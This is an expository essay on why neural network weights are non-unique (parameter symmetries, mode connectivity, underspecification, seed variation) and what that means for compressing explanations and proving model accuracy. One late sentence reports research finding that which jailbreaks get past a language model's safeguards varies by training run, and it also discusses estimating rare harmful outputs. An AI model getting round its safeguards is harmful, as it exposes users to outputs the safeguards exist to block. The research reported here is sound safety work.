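# Non-uniqueness of neural network weights and the compressibility of explanations

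## Weights, behaviour and explanations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them automatically using examples. An engineer may therefore know a network's design, its training data and the value of every weight, and still not know how the network gets from a question to an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the parts of a trained network and looking for an algorithm that a person can follow.

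Explaining a network's behaviour from its weights is hard for two reasons. Training the same architecture twice usually produces different weights, even when both networks score equally well. And a network of ordinary size can represent so many functions that a short description of any one of them is likely to leave out something important. How much the omissions matter depends on what the description is for. A rough description can still be useful with a few omissions, but a guarantee about every possible input has to account for each one, which takes computation.

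### How weights fix a function

The simplest useful layer takes a list of numbers x and computes h = ReLU(Wx + c). Here W is a grid of weights, c is a list of more weights, and ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit") replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of h is called a hidden unit, or neuron. A final layer multiplies each hidden unit by another weight and adds the results. A network built from such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

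Three hidden units are enough to find the larger of two numbers a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b), h₃ = ReLU(−b)

output = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

The last two terms add up to b, and the first adds a − b when a is larger. For a = 7 and b = 4, the sum is 3 + 4 − 0 = 7. The weights in these formulas are all 1, −1 or 0, and they determine the output for every pair of numbers. Swapping a and b throughout gives different weights that compute the same function, and so does renumbering the hidden units. Such a change, which leaves the output the same on every input, is called a parameter symmetry.

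A network's architecture is the number of layers and units it has and the way they connect. Its expressivity is the range of functions it can represent with some choice of weights. Training starts from random weights, measures the network's error on some examples, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The random seed is a number that determines the random parts of this process, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing only the seed usually leads to different final weights.

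Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. Attention layers mix information across tokens, MLP layers transform each token separately, and both add their results to these lists (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*). An attention layer gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the numbers those tokens carry. If the scores rise steeply with the size of the number each token carries, the largest number dominates the average.

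### The problem as Gross and colleagues state it

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that particular networks are accurate globally, meaning over their whole range of inputs. Most earlier verification work had covered only behaviour close to one input. They write that architectures are highly expressive, and that networks with similar training and performance may have learned "significantly different weights". They argue that this makes it difficult to compress an explanation of global behaviour while keeping it close enough to the network's real mechanisms for efficient verification, especially for anyone who knows only the architecture or the training procedure.

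Gross and colleagues cite two papers for expressivity. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) assert that networks are highly expressive and that this leads them to "uninterpretable solutions", but their experiments concern other matters. The evidence comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), cited in a 2021 version. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers once on true labels and once on random ones. One network with about 1.6 million weights fitted both training sets perfectly. On new images, it scored about 86% after training on true labels and 10%, which is chance, after training on random ones. The architecture and training settings were the same both times, so they are not enough to determine what a network has learned.

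Gross and colleagues cite two studies of small networks that do algebra as evidence that weights differ. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Five seeds gave five nearly perfect networks that all worked by rotations on a circle, but each used its own handful of rotation frequencies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the work to other algebraic operations and concluded that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the rest. Both papers support the claim they are cited for, but they also report a common scheme underlying the variation, which Gross and colleagues don't mention in that sentence.

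Gross and colleagues cite no source for the last step, from expressivity and differing weights to the difficulty of short explanations, and it does not necessarily follow. A network whose architecture can represent a vast number of functions may still have learned a simple one. Two sets of weights may also share one explanation, as the two ways of finding the larger of a and b nearly do. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds to pick the largest of four numbers, and found that all of them worked in much the same way.

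### Equal accuracy, four possible differences

Two networks with the same test score can differ in their weights, their outputs on unusual inputs, the algorithm they carry out, and the explanation researchers give of them. A difference in one does not imply a difference in the others. For example, applying a parameter symmetry changes the weights but not the outputs, the algorithm or the explanation.

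Two networks that do about equally well on ordinary tests can still give different outputs on other inputs. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes to read handwritten digits, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. They then computed tiny distortions that made one network misread every image, and tested the other network on the same distorted images. The larger network misread 6.6% of the images distorted to fool the smaller one, and the smaller network misread 20.3% of those distorted to fool the larger one.

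Neural networks can give the same answers using different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on; another counts to find duplicates. They built 600 transformers based on six variants of these methods, and all were at least 96% accurate. The result shows that different algorithms can reach similar accuracy, but because these networks came from hand-written programs, it doesn't show how often training produces such different algorithms.

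Even a single network with fixed weights may have several mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of how particular weights produce a network's behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide such an explanation into the algorithm (the "what") and the place in the network that carries it out (the "where"). The place is often a circuit, a subset of the network's components thought to produce the behaviour. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms for the same circuit. Since these explanations all fit the same weights, the choice between them depends on the researcher's criteria.

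### What a guarantee costs

Compression means replacing the full network with something shorter. Length can be measured in words, in free parameters or, as Gross and colleagues do, in the arithmetic operations needed to check a proof. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network actually computes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, judge explanations only by their faithfulness and complexity. An explanation can do well on one and fail completely on the other. Researchers often study a language model using a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate part of it, and Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in that displays the same harmless features whatever the input. It would be simple and perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model.

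Verification means proving a claim, typically a lower bound on the network's accuracy, for every input the claim covers. To derive such a bound from an explanation, whoever writes the proof has to assume that every unexplained part of the network reduces accuracy as much as it possibly could, so a lossy explanation leads to a weak bound.

It takes no computation to prove that a network is at least 0% accurate, but this bound is vacuous because it holds for every network. A brute-force check, which runs the network on every possible input, gives the exact accuracy but soon requires an impractical amount of computation. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, each from 0 to 63, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The number of possible inputs is also very large for real text. *Rare Event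 Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens.

Running the network on half of the inputs and finding every answer correct proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation of brute force. Gross and colleagues draw this relationship between computation and the proven bound as a straight line in their conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). An explanation is useful for verification if it gives a better bound than the line for the same computation, or the same bound for less. A compact proof is one that takes much less computation to check than brute force. For the 20-number networks, one such proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. The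 true accuracy, which could only be estimated, was about 99.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether anything similar can work for large networks. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group that funded the project, thinks it cannot. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must cover every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question, and that each interaction adds an error term that loosens the bound. Gross and colleagues consider the question open and link it to whether interpretability itself will scale. Results so far favour the pessimistic view. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method for turning one kind of explanation into a proof, and tests it on a language model with 33 million weights. The method gives useful bounds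 for single MLP layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model.

### Twenty bits, of which three matter

Suppose a network takes 20 bits and answers yes or no. A brute-force check must run it on all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. If someone has proved that the answer depends on only 3 specific bits, there are 2³ = 8 cases, and running the network once for each case determines its answer on every input. Without that proof, the eight runs determine the answers only for the eight inputs tested, and the other 1,048,568 remain unchecked.

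The proof can come from the weights. If every first-layer weight on the other 17 bits is exactly zero, those bits cannot influence the output. With ten hidden units, that means checking 170 weights.

Training seldom leaves exact zeros, though. Suppose these 170 weights are at most 0.001 in size and the ten output weights at most 1. The 17 bits together can then shift each hidden unit by at most 0.017, and the output by at most 0.17. Eight runs with the 17 bits set to zero are still enough, provided that each output clears the dividing line between yes and no by more than 0.17. If one of them clears it by only 0.1, the proof no longer covers any of the 131,072 inputs in that case. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 87.5%, although the network may in fact answer every input correctly. If the stray weights were ten times larger, the allowance would grow to 1.7, and the proof could easily fail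 for the other seven cases too. "Only three bits matter" may still be a very good description of the network, but it would no longer be accurate enough to prove much.

### Why sampling is not proof

Sampling avoids this problem by running the network on randomly drawn inputs and counting the mistakes. It takes little compute and is hard to improve on for estimating average accuracy, but it relies on unseen inputs resembling the sampled ones.

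One extra hidden unit can make the 20-bit network answer wrongly whenever the 17 irrelevant bits are all 1, since ReLU(sum of the 17 bits − 16) is zero for every other pattern of those bits. The fault affects eight inputs, or one in 131,072. Someone who tests 10,000 random inputs has about a 93% chance of seeing no mistakes. They could then correctly say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.03%, even though the network has the fault. The fault is easy to see in the weights, where seventeen values are 1 but should be 0 according to the explanation.

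Trained networks have blind spots of this sort. Szegedy and colleagues' smaller digit classifier made no errors under random noise of size 0.1, yet calculated distortions averaging 0.058 caused an error every time. For language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Plain sampling needs a billion runs, on average, to produce a one-in-a-billion failure, but a model in mass use will eventually produce one.

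Two more targeted sampling methods help estimate the probability of rare failures, but neither rules out a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, outperformed plain sampling on small transformers by searching for inputs that produce the rare output. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, direct more samples to unfinished texts that look more likely to end in failure.

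A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's behaviour that researchers deduce from its weights, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. In Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the researchers estimate a network's average output without running the network, and for wide networks their estimates are more accurate than sampling. Such an estimate is a best guess rather than a proof. A proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever nobody has explained, while Alignment Research Center researchers assume that the unexplained part has no special structure. For the networks that pick the largest number, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. An estimate may change if someone later finds structure that the researchers missed.

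## How many weight settings compute the same function

The following network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons and nine weights:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b + 1), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 3)

output = 4h₁ − 5h₂ + 1

For a = 3 and b = 2, h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 2, so the output is 20 − 10 + 1 = 11. Swapping the neurons gives h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 3), h₂ = ReLU(2a − b + 1) and output = −5h₁ + 4h₂ + 1. Eight of the nine weights are different, but the output is still the sum of the same three terms, so it is the same as before for every a and b.

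Next, we can double the incoming weights of the neuron that computes 2a − b + 1, including the constant, and halve its outgoing weight from 4 to 2. The neuron now computes ReLU(4a − 2b + 2), which is 10, and contributes 2 × 10 = 20 to the output, as before. The output stays the same on every input because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. This fails for negative c, which would turn the neuron on where it used to be off.

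A layer of n neurons has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512 neurons. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for three such layers and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. For comparison, the observable universe has perhaps 10⁸² atoms. The random seed alone determines which of these orderings training reaches. Each of a layer's n neurons also has its own scaling factor, which can be any positive number, so the layer's rescalings form a continuous family with n dimensions.

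An accuracy bound for one weight setting also holds for all its reordered and rescaled copies, so a researcher can explain whichever copy has the tidiest numbers. Some researchers do this with small recurrent networks.

### Attention has more freedom

An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, scores pairs of tokens. It multiplies one token's list of numbers x by a matrix W_Q and the other token's list y by a matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the results:

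score = (xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ

The two matrices affect the score only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them gives W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, which is the same product. If the head is only one number wide, M is a single number that rescales the two sides, for example by doubling one and halving the other. In a wider head, M can also rotate and mix the entries. The two matrices that determine what a head copies from one token to another can be changed in the same way.

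For a head of width 64, M contains 4,096 numbers, so the two pairs give 8,192 dimensions of freedom. If each token is represented by 768 numbers, the head has 196,608 weights, and about 4% of them are redundant.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists other symmetries of transformers. Reordering the heads in a layer doesn't change the function. Nor does splitting a head into two that attend in the same way, with one producing, say, 30% of the original output and the other 70%. The lists of numbers that tokens carry through the whole network can also be rotated, provided that every matrix reading from or writing to them is rotated to match.

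Rotations matter for interpretability because they can change what individual neurons respond to. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a set of research notes, gives the example of a neuron that responds to one grandmother's face. If rotating a layer left the network's output unchanged, there would be equivalent networks in which no single neuron responded to her, and the match between neuron and face would be an accident of training. Rotating the outputs of W_Q and W_K together does leave the network's output unchanged, so their individual entries have no fixed meaning. Rotating a layer of ReLU neurons would normally change the output, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. These neurons can still be reordered and rescaled, but each one keeps responding to the same inputs.

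### When a function determines its weights

The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where neurons switch on or off. In the two-neuron network, the creases are the lines 2a − b + 1 = 0 and a + b − 3 = 0. Someone who saw only the outputs could find the first line and read off the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 : −1 : 1, but not their size. Doubling these weights and halving the output weight from 4 to 2 gives the same line, 4a − 2b + 2 = 0, and the same change in slope across it, since 4 × (2, −1) = 2 × (4, −2) = (8, −4). The output is constant only in the region where both neurons are off, which shows on which side of each line its neuron is on. So the function determines all the weights of this network, up to the order and scale of the neurons.

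Deeper networks are more complicated because the creases of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) uses these bends to recover weights from outputs alone. Its algorithm searches along random lines for points where the slope changes and fits a flat crease through each point. Creases that stay straight far from these points belong to first-layer neurons. The algorithm calculates the next layer's weights from the bends in the other creases. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. The proof requires that the creases of connected neurons cross and that no later layer hides them.

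Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, studied architectures with a single output, whose earlier layers each have at least two neurons and never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling, apart from a vanishingly small set of degenerate alternatives. Other networks with the same architecture may have additional symmetries. The abstract calls reordering and rescaling "the only function-preserving weight transformations", which is right for transformations that preserve the function of every network with that architecture.

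Later work extended the result to more architectures. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a non-zero volume of weight settings has no extra symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proved the same for every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. So the number of independent ways to change the function by adjusting the weights is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. For the network at the start of this section, that is 9 − 2 = 7.

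### Hidden symmetries

Researchers use the term "hidden symmetries" for symmetries other than reordering and rescaling. The simplest comes from a neuron that always outputs zero. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1). Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the result is always zero, and changing the −2 to −2.5 has no effect. Grigsby and colleagues describe three other sources. Two neurons in successive layers may never be active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may discard detail that earlier layers produced. Or the outputs of a layer may all lie in a plane, so that some changes to the next neuron's weights and bias don't affect its output.

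To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. For each setting, they counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights changed the function. A count below the maximum means that some weights are redundant. Among networks with four layers, 25% reached the maximum when the input and hidden layers were 5 wide, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With six layers, the figures were 1%, 3% and 5%. They used untrained networks and left the effect of training for future work. Still, the results suggest that weight settings without hidden symmetries, which the theorems show exist, can be rare in deep and narrow networks.

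Deleting spare neurons does not always remove hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar constructed a region of weight settings in which every neuron is necessary but the weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Checking a network one pair of successive layers at a time can also miss hidden symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) constructs networks in which the function of each pair determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights.

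For one family of networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues found every symmetry of the non-degenerate weight settings. This gives an algorithm that decides from the weights alone whether two settings compute the same function, in time polynomial in the size of the network. Testing could not prove that two networks always agree, because there are infinitely many inputs. However, the algorithm detects only exact equality, and two networks from separate training runs almost never compute exactly the same function.

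### Matching separately trained networks

The identifiability theorems don't apply to networks that merely behave alike, so researchers have tried a looser test. They reorder the neurons of one network to match the other, average the two sets of weights, and check whether the averaged network still works. Averaging fails badly when the neurons don't match. For example, averaging the two-neuron network with its own swapped copy turns both hidden neurons into ReLU(1.5a − 1), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. For a = 3 and b = 2, the output is −2.5 instead of 11. Undoing the swap before averaging gives 11.

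The usual measure is the loss barrier. If L(θ) is the error of a network with weights θ, the barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

It is the largest extra error along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's. When it is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) first measured barriers without reordering. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier was 0.02 on handwritten digits and 0.49 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For VGG16, a much deeper network, it was 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so the averaged network did about as badly as guessing. They conjectured that reordering would remove the barrier between most networks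 that standard training finds, if the networks are wide enough. They set rescaling aside because training tends to favour one balanced scale but is equally likely to produce any ordering.

Entezari and colleagues relied mostly on indirect evidence because there are far too many orderings to search. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between random reorderings of a single network. The two sets of barriers behaved similarly across widths, depths and datasets, as expected if separate training runs produced reorderings of one solution. But the comparison doesn't show which reordering would match any given pair. They proved the conjecture only for untrained, wide networks with one hidden layer.

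Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the actual orderings. Their fastest method uses only the weights. It reorders one layer at a time to make the second network's weights as similar as possible to the first's, keeping the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes, whereas finding the best ordering of all layers together is computationally intractable in general. They also tried matching neurons that respond to the same training examples, and a slow method that adjusts the ordering to reduce the averaged network's error.

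On handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. On CIFAR-10, the weight-based method did so for a widened version of the image classifier ResNet20, the first such result for two independently trained networks of this type. It failed at the ordinary width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find matching orderings early in training. They also constructed two solutions that no reordering connects, though ordinary training does not find solutions like these. The match between networks therefore comes from training as well as architecture. A failed search is only weak evidence that no matching ordering exists, since it leaves nearly all orderings untried.

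Part of the remaining barrier comes from averaging. Even well-matched neurons don't respond identically, so their average varies less than either neuron does. If their responses have a correlation of 0.4, for example, the average has only 70% of the original variance, and the loss builds up through the layers. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the neurons of the averaged network, which reduced the barrier by 74% for ResNet50 on ImageNet and by 90% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Because rescaling changes what the averaged network computes, its success is evidence that the two original networks have similar neurons, but weaker evidence that one is a reordering of the other.

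*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the conjecture, in which every pair of networks has some ordering of neurons that connects them, from stronger versions, in which one ordering per network works for all pairs at once. If only the weak version holds, researchers can compare any two networks neuron by neuron, but there may be no standard numbering that would let an explanation use "neuron 37" to mean the same thing in all of them.

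### Results from 2025 and 2026

For transformers, reordering neurons is often not enough. Theus and colleagues found that barriers remained after this step, so they also used the other symmetries. They fitted one rotation for the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and matched attention heads by comparing the products of their paired matrices, which are the same whatever M is. This gave the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained transformers, for images and for text (GPT-2). Letting one neuron correspond to a blend of several improved the fit further. Theus and colleagues acknowledge that such blends preserve the function only approximately, so the improvement shows how similar the networks are but doesn't reveal another exact symmetry.

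Theory has advanced mainly for simple networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers networks without ReLU, where each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. With a single hidden neuron, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have the product 6, but no continuous path connects them while keeping that product, because a weight would have to pass through zero. With two or more hidden neurons in each layer and invertible weight matrices, reordering the neurons always makes such a path possible, though it may not be straight. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhan, Li and Wu found in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* that the barrier left after reordering falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider.

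*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly summarizes the field as finding that straight paths usually fail between raw weights but often work once researchers account for symmetries. The evidence supports little more than "often." Barriers also measure average error, which can hide differences on unusual inputs. Some differences remain under any symmetry. For example, renumbering neurons can't change the rotation frequencies that distinguish Nanda and colleagues' clock-arithmetic networks from one another.

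### How redundancy saves bits

If N weight settings compute the same function, a sender can transmit the function using whichever setting has the shortest description, and save up to log₂N bits. For example, the sender can list the neurons in increasing order of their first weight. The receiver then knows that each first weight is at least as large as the one before, and needs fewer bits to identify it.

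Reordering 512 neurons saves log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits, which is less than 8 bits per neuron. If each neuron has 512 incoming weights of 16 bits each, the layer's 262,144 weights take up about 4.2 million bits, so reordering saves less than 0.1%. Rescaling saves about 0.2%, because the sender can fix the size of one weight per neuron at 1.

Accepting small errors allows much larger savings. For example, a neuron might have one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, with the ReLU left out for simplicity. If the network does best when the neuron contributes nothing, the error grows as (uv)². When either weight is zero, the other can be anything, so the best settings form a cross. If two separate weights must each be zero, the error is instead u² + v². When u and v are random numbers between −1 and 1 and the error may be at most 0.0001, about 5.6% of settings are good enough for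 the cross and 0.008% for the separate weights. Picking out a good setting therefore takes about 4 bits for the cross and 14 for the separate weights. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter adds about 3 bits for the cross and 7 for the separate weights.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes this with a number λ, the local learning coefficient. The share of nearby weight settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so describing one of them takes about λ × log₂(1/ε) bits. For d weights that each have their own correct value, λ is d/2, so it is 1 for the two separate weights. For the cross, it is ½. Each dimension of rescaling makes one direction perfectly flat and normally lowers λ by ½. Reordering creates copies elsewhere in the space of weights without changing λ, so it saves the same number of bits at any precision.

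*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to compression. It considers codes that first describe a network's weights and then use the network to describe the data, and proves that one such code has an excess length that depends on λ when there is a lot of data. It also tests several ways of compressing Pythia, a family of open language models, such as storing each weight with fewer bits or replacing a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. Estimates of λ tracked how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. This is a correlation within one family of models, but it supports the idea that flat directions account for much of the compressibility. Compression doesn't make the models any easier to verify by brute force, since a compressed model has just as many possible inputs.

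*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much pattern there is in the weights themselves. It starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute this in general, so the researchers used an approximation that gives lower values when blocks repeat. They compared 200 image models before and after training and concluded that training creates repeated structure. They also trained networks whose weights had to consist of blocks from a small shared set, and these performed about as well as unrestricted ones. A million 16-bit weights, for example, normally take 16 million bits. If they consist of blocks of four, with only 256 different blocks, listing the blocks takes 16,384 bits and recording which one goes where takes 2 million, about an eightfold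 saving.

However, some weight settings can take longer to describe than others that compute the same function. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by a different arbitrary factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by that same factor, would destroy most of the repeated blocks without changing any output. This would raise the approximate Kolmogorov complexity but leave λ unchanged.

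## Language models trained identically except for the random seed

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it (trained it further) 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same BERT weights and used the same examples. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

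Each of the 100 networks correctly labeled between 83.6% and 84.8% of new examples from MNLI, the collection used for training. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, and all 100 mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 examples.

The researchers then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first often follows from it, so a network can do well by checking for shared words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this one ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks also shared some weaknesses. For example, none scored above 4% when the first sentence was in the passive voice.

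The best and worst networks gave different answers to about 66% of the swapped sentences, so they compute different functions. Renumbering neurons cannot explain the spread, because it is a parameter symmetry and leaves every output the same. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the 100 networks form two groups, one that uses grammar and one that relies on shared words, with a loss barrier between them. All the runs started from the same BERT weights, so their neurons were probably already in matching order, and renumbering them would be unlikely to remove that barrier.

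### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified, since 3 and 7 satisfy it, and so do 5 and 5.

Let R(f) be the average error of a predictor f on data like the training data, and let F* be the set of predictors that training could return and that have close to the lowest R. The members of F* have about the same R, so a bigger test set of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them. But they can disagree on inputs that are rare or missing in that data, and the seed determines which one training returns.

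When the problem is underspecification, networks retrained with different seeds fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all. A fault in the data affects them all, as in D'Amour and colleagues' example of skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. A network that minimizes its error on such photographs will use the ink, whatever its seed.

D'Amour and colleagues trained a large version of BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting networks' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then used each network to compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two ratings shows which gender a network associates with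 the job. The correlation between these gaps and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across networks. Accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation (a rank correlation of 0.21), so choosing the most accurate network would hardly have helped to avoid gender stereotypes.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating BERT's pretraining would add to the variation they saw. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks from their five pretraining runs differed systematically on HANS and similar tests. They conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained network, not an architecture or a learning algorithm.

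Differences in ordinary test scores can be much less meaningful. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the standard-sized BERT on another task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but only an estimated 0.21 would remain with an unlimited test set. The rest depended on which examples were in the test. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

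### Fifty retrained language models

For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained from scratch five Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the originals, this gave ten seeds for each size. The seed changed the starting weights and how the training documents were shuffled, but every run used the same documents.

Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but answers to individual questions often differed. The researchers measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%, because (0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. However, simple classifiers could extract about as much grammatical information from one seed's internal representations as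 from another's, and the main phases of learning came at similar times.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million weights, the training error jumped suddenly and the final scores were clearly worse than the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a higher failure rate, three out of eight, for an ordinary training recipe. The five good runs ended with a perplexity (roughly the number of next tokens a model's prediction is split between) of 19.0 to 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper adds that broken models can be "deceptively legible", so being easy to interpret is no evidence that a model's training went well.

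Some effects persist across seeds in larger models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies the effect of training on artificial data before ordinary text. In models with 3 billion weights, trained with three seeds, the effect went in the same direction in every category of practical task, but on a grammar test it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

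*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained with different random seeds. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then quickly grew apart as they started to use context, even though they all kept improving. The larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions became fairly similar for common words and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, they ended further apart than before training, when every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability.

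Safety behaviour also varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found across 75 training runs that which harmful requests get past a model's safeguards depends much more on the run than on its data. Rerunning one seed changed the pattern almost as much as using a new one.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

An average over seeds can hide that some models succeed completely and others fail completely. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The training examples, such as turning "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", fit two rules. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The dog that can bark has eaten", the first rule gives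 "Has the dog that can bark eaten?" and the second gives "Can the dog that bark has eaten?"

The researchers tested models trained with 80 different seeds on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. A model that always follows the first rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the second scores 0%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. The deeper models followed one rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which rule they learned.

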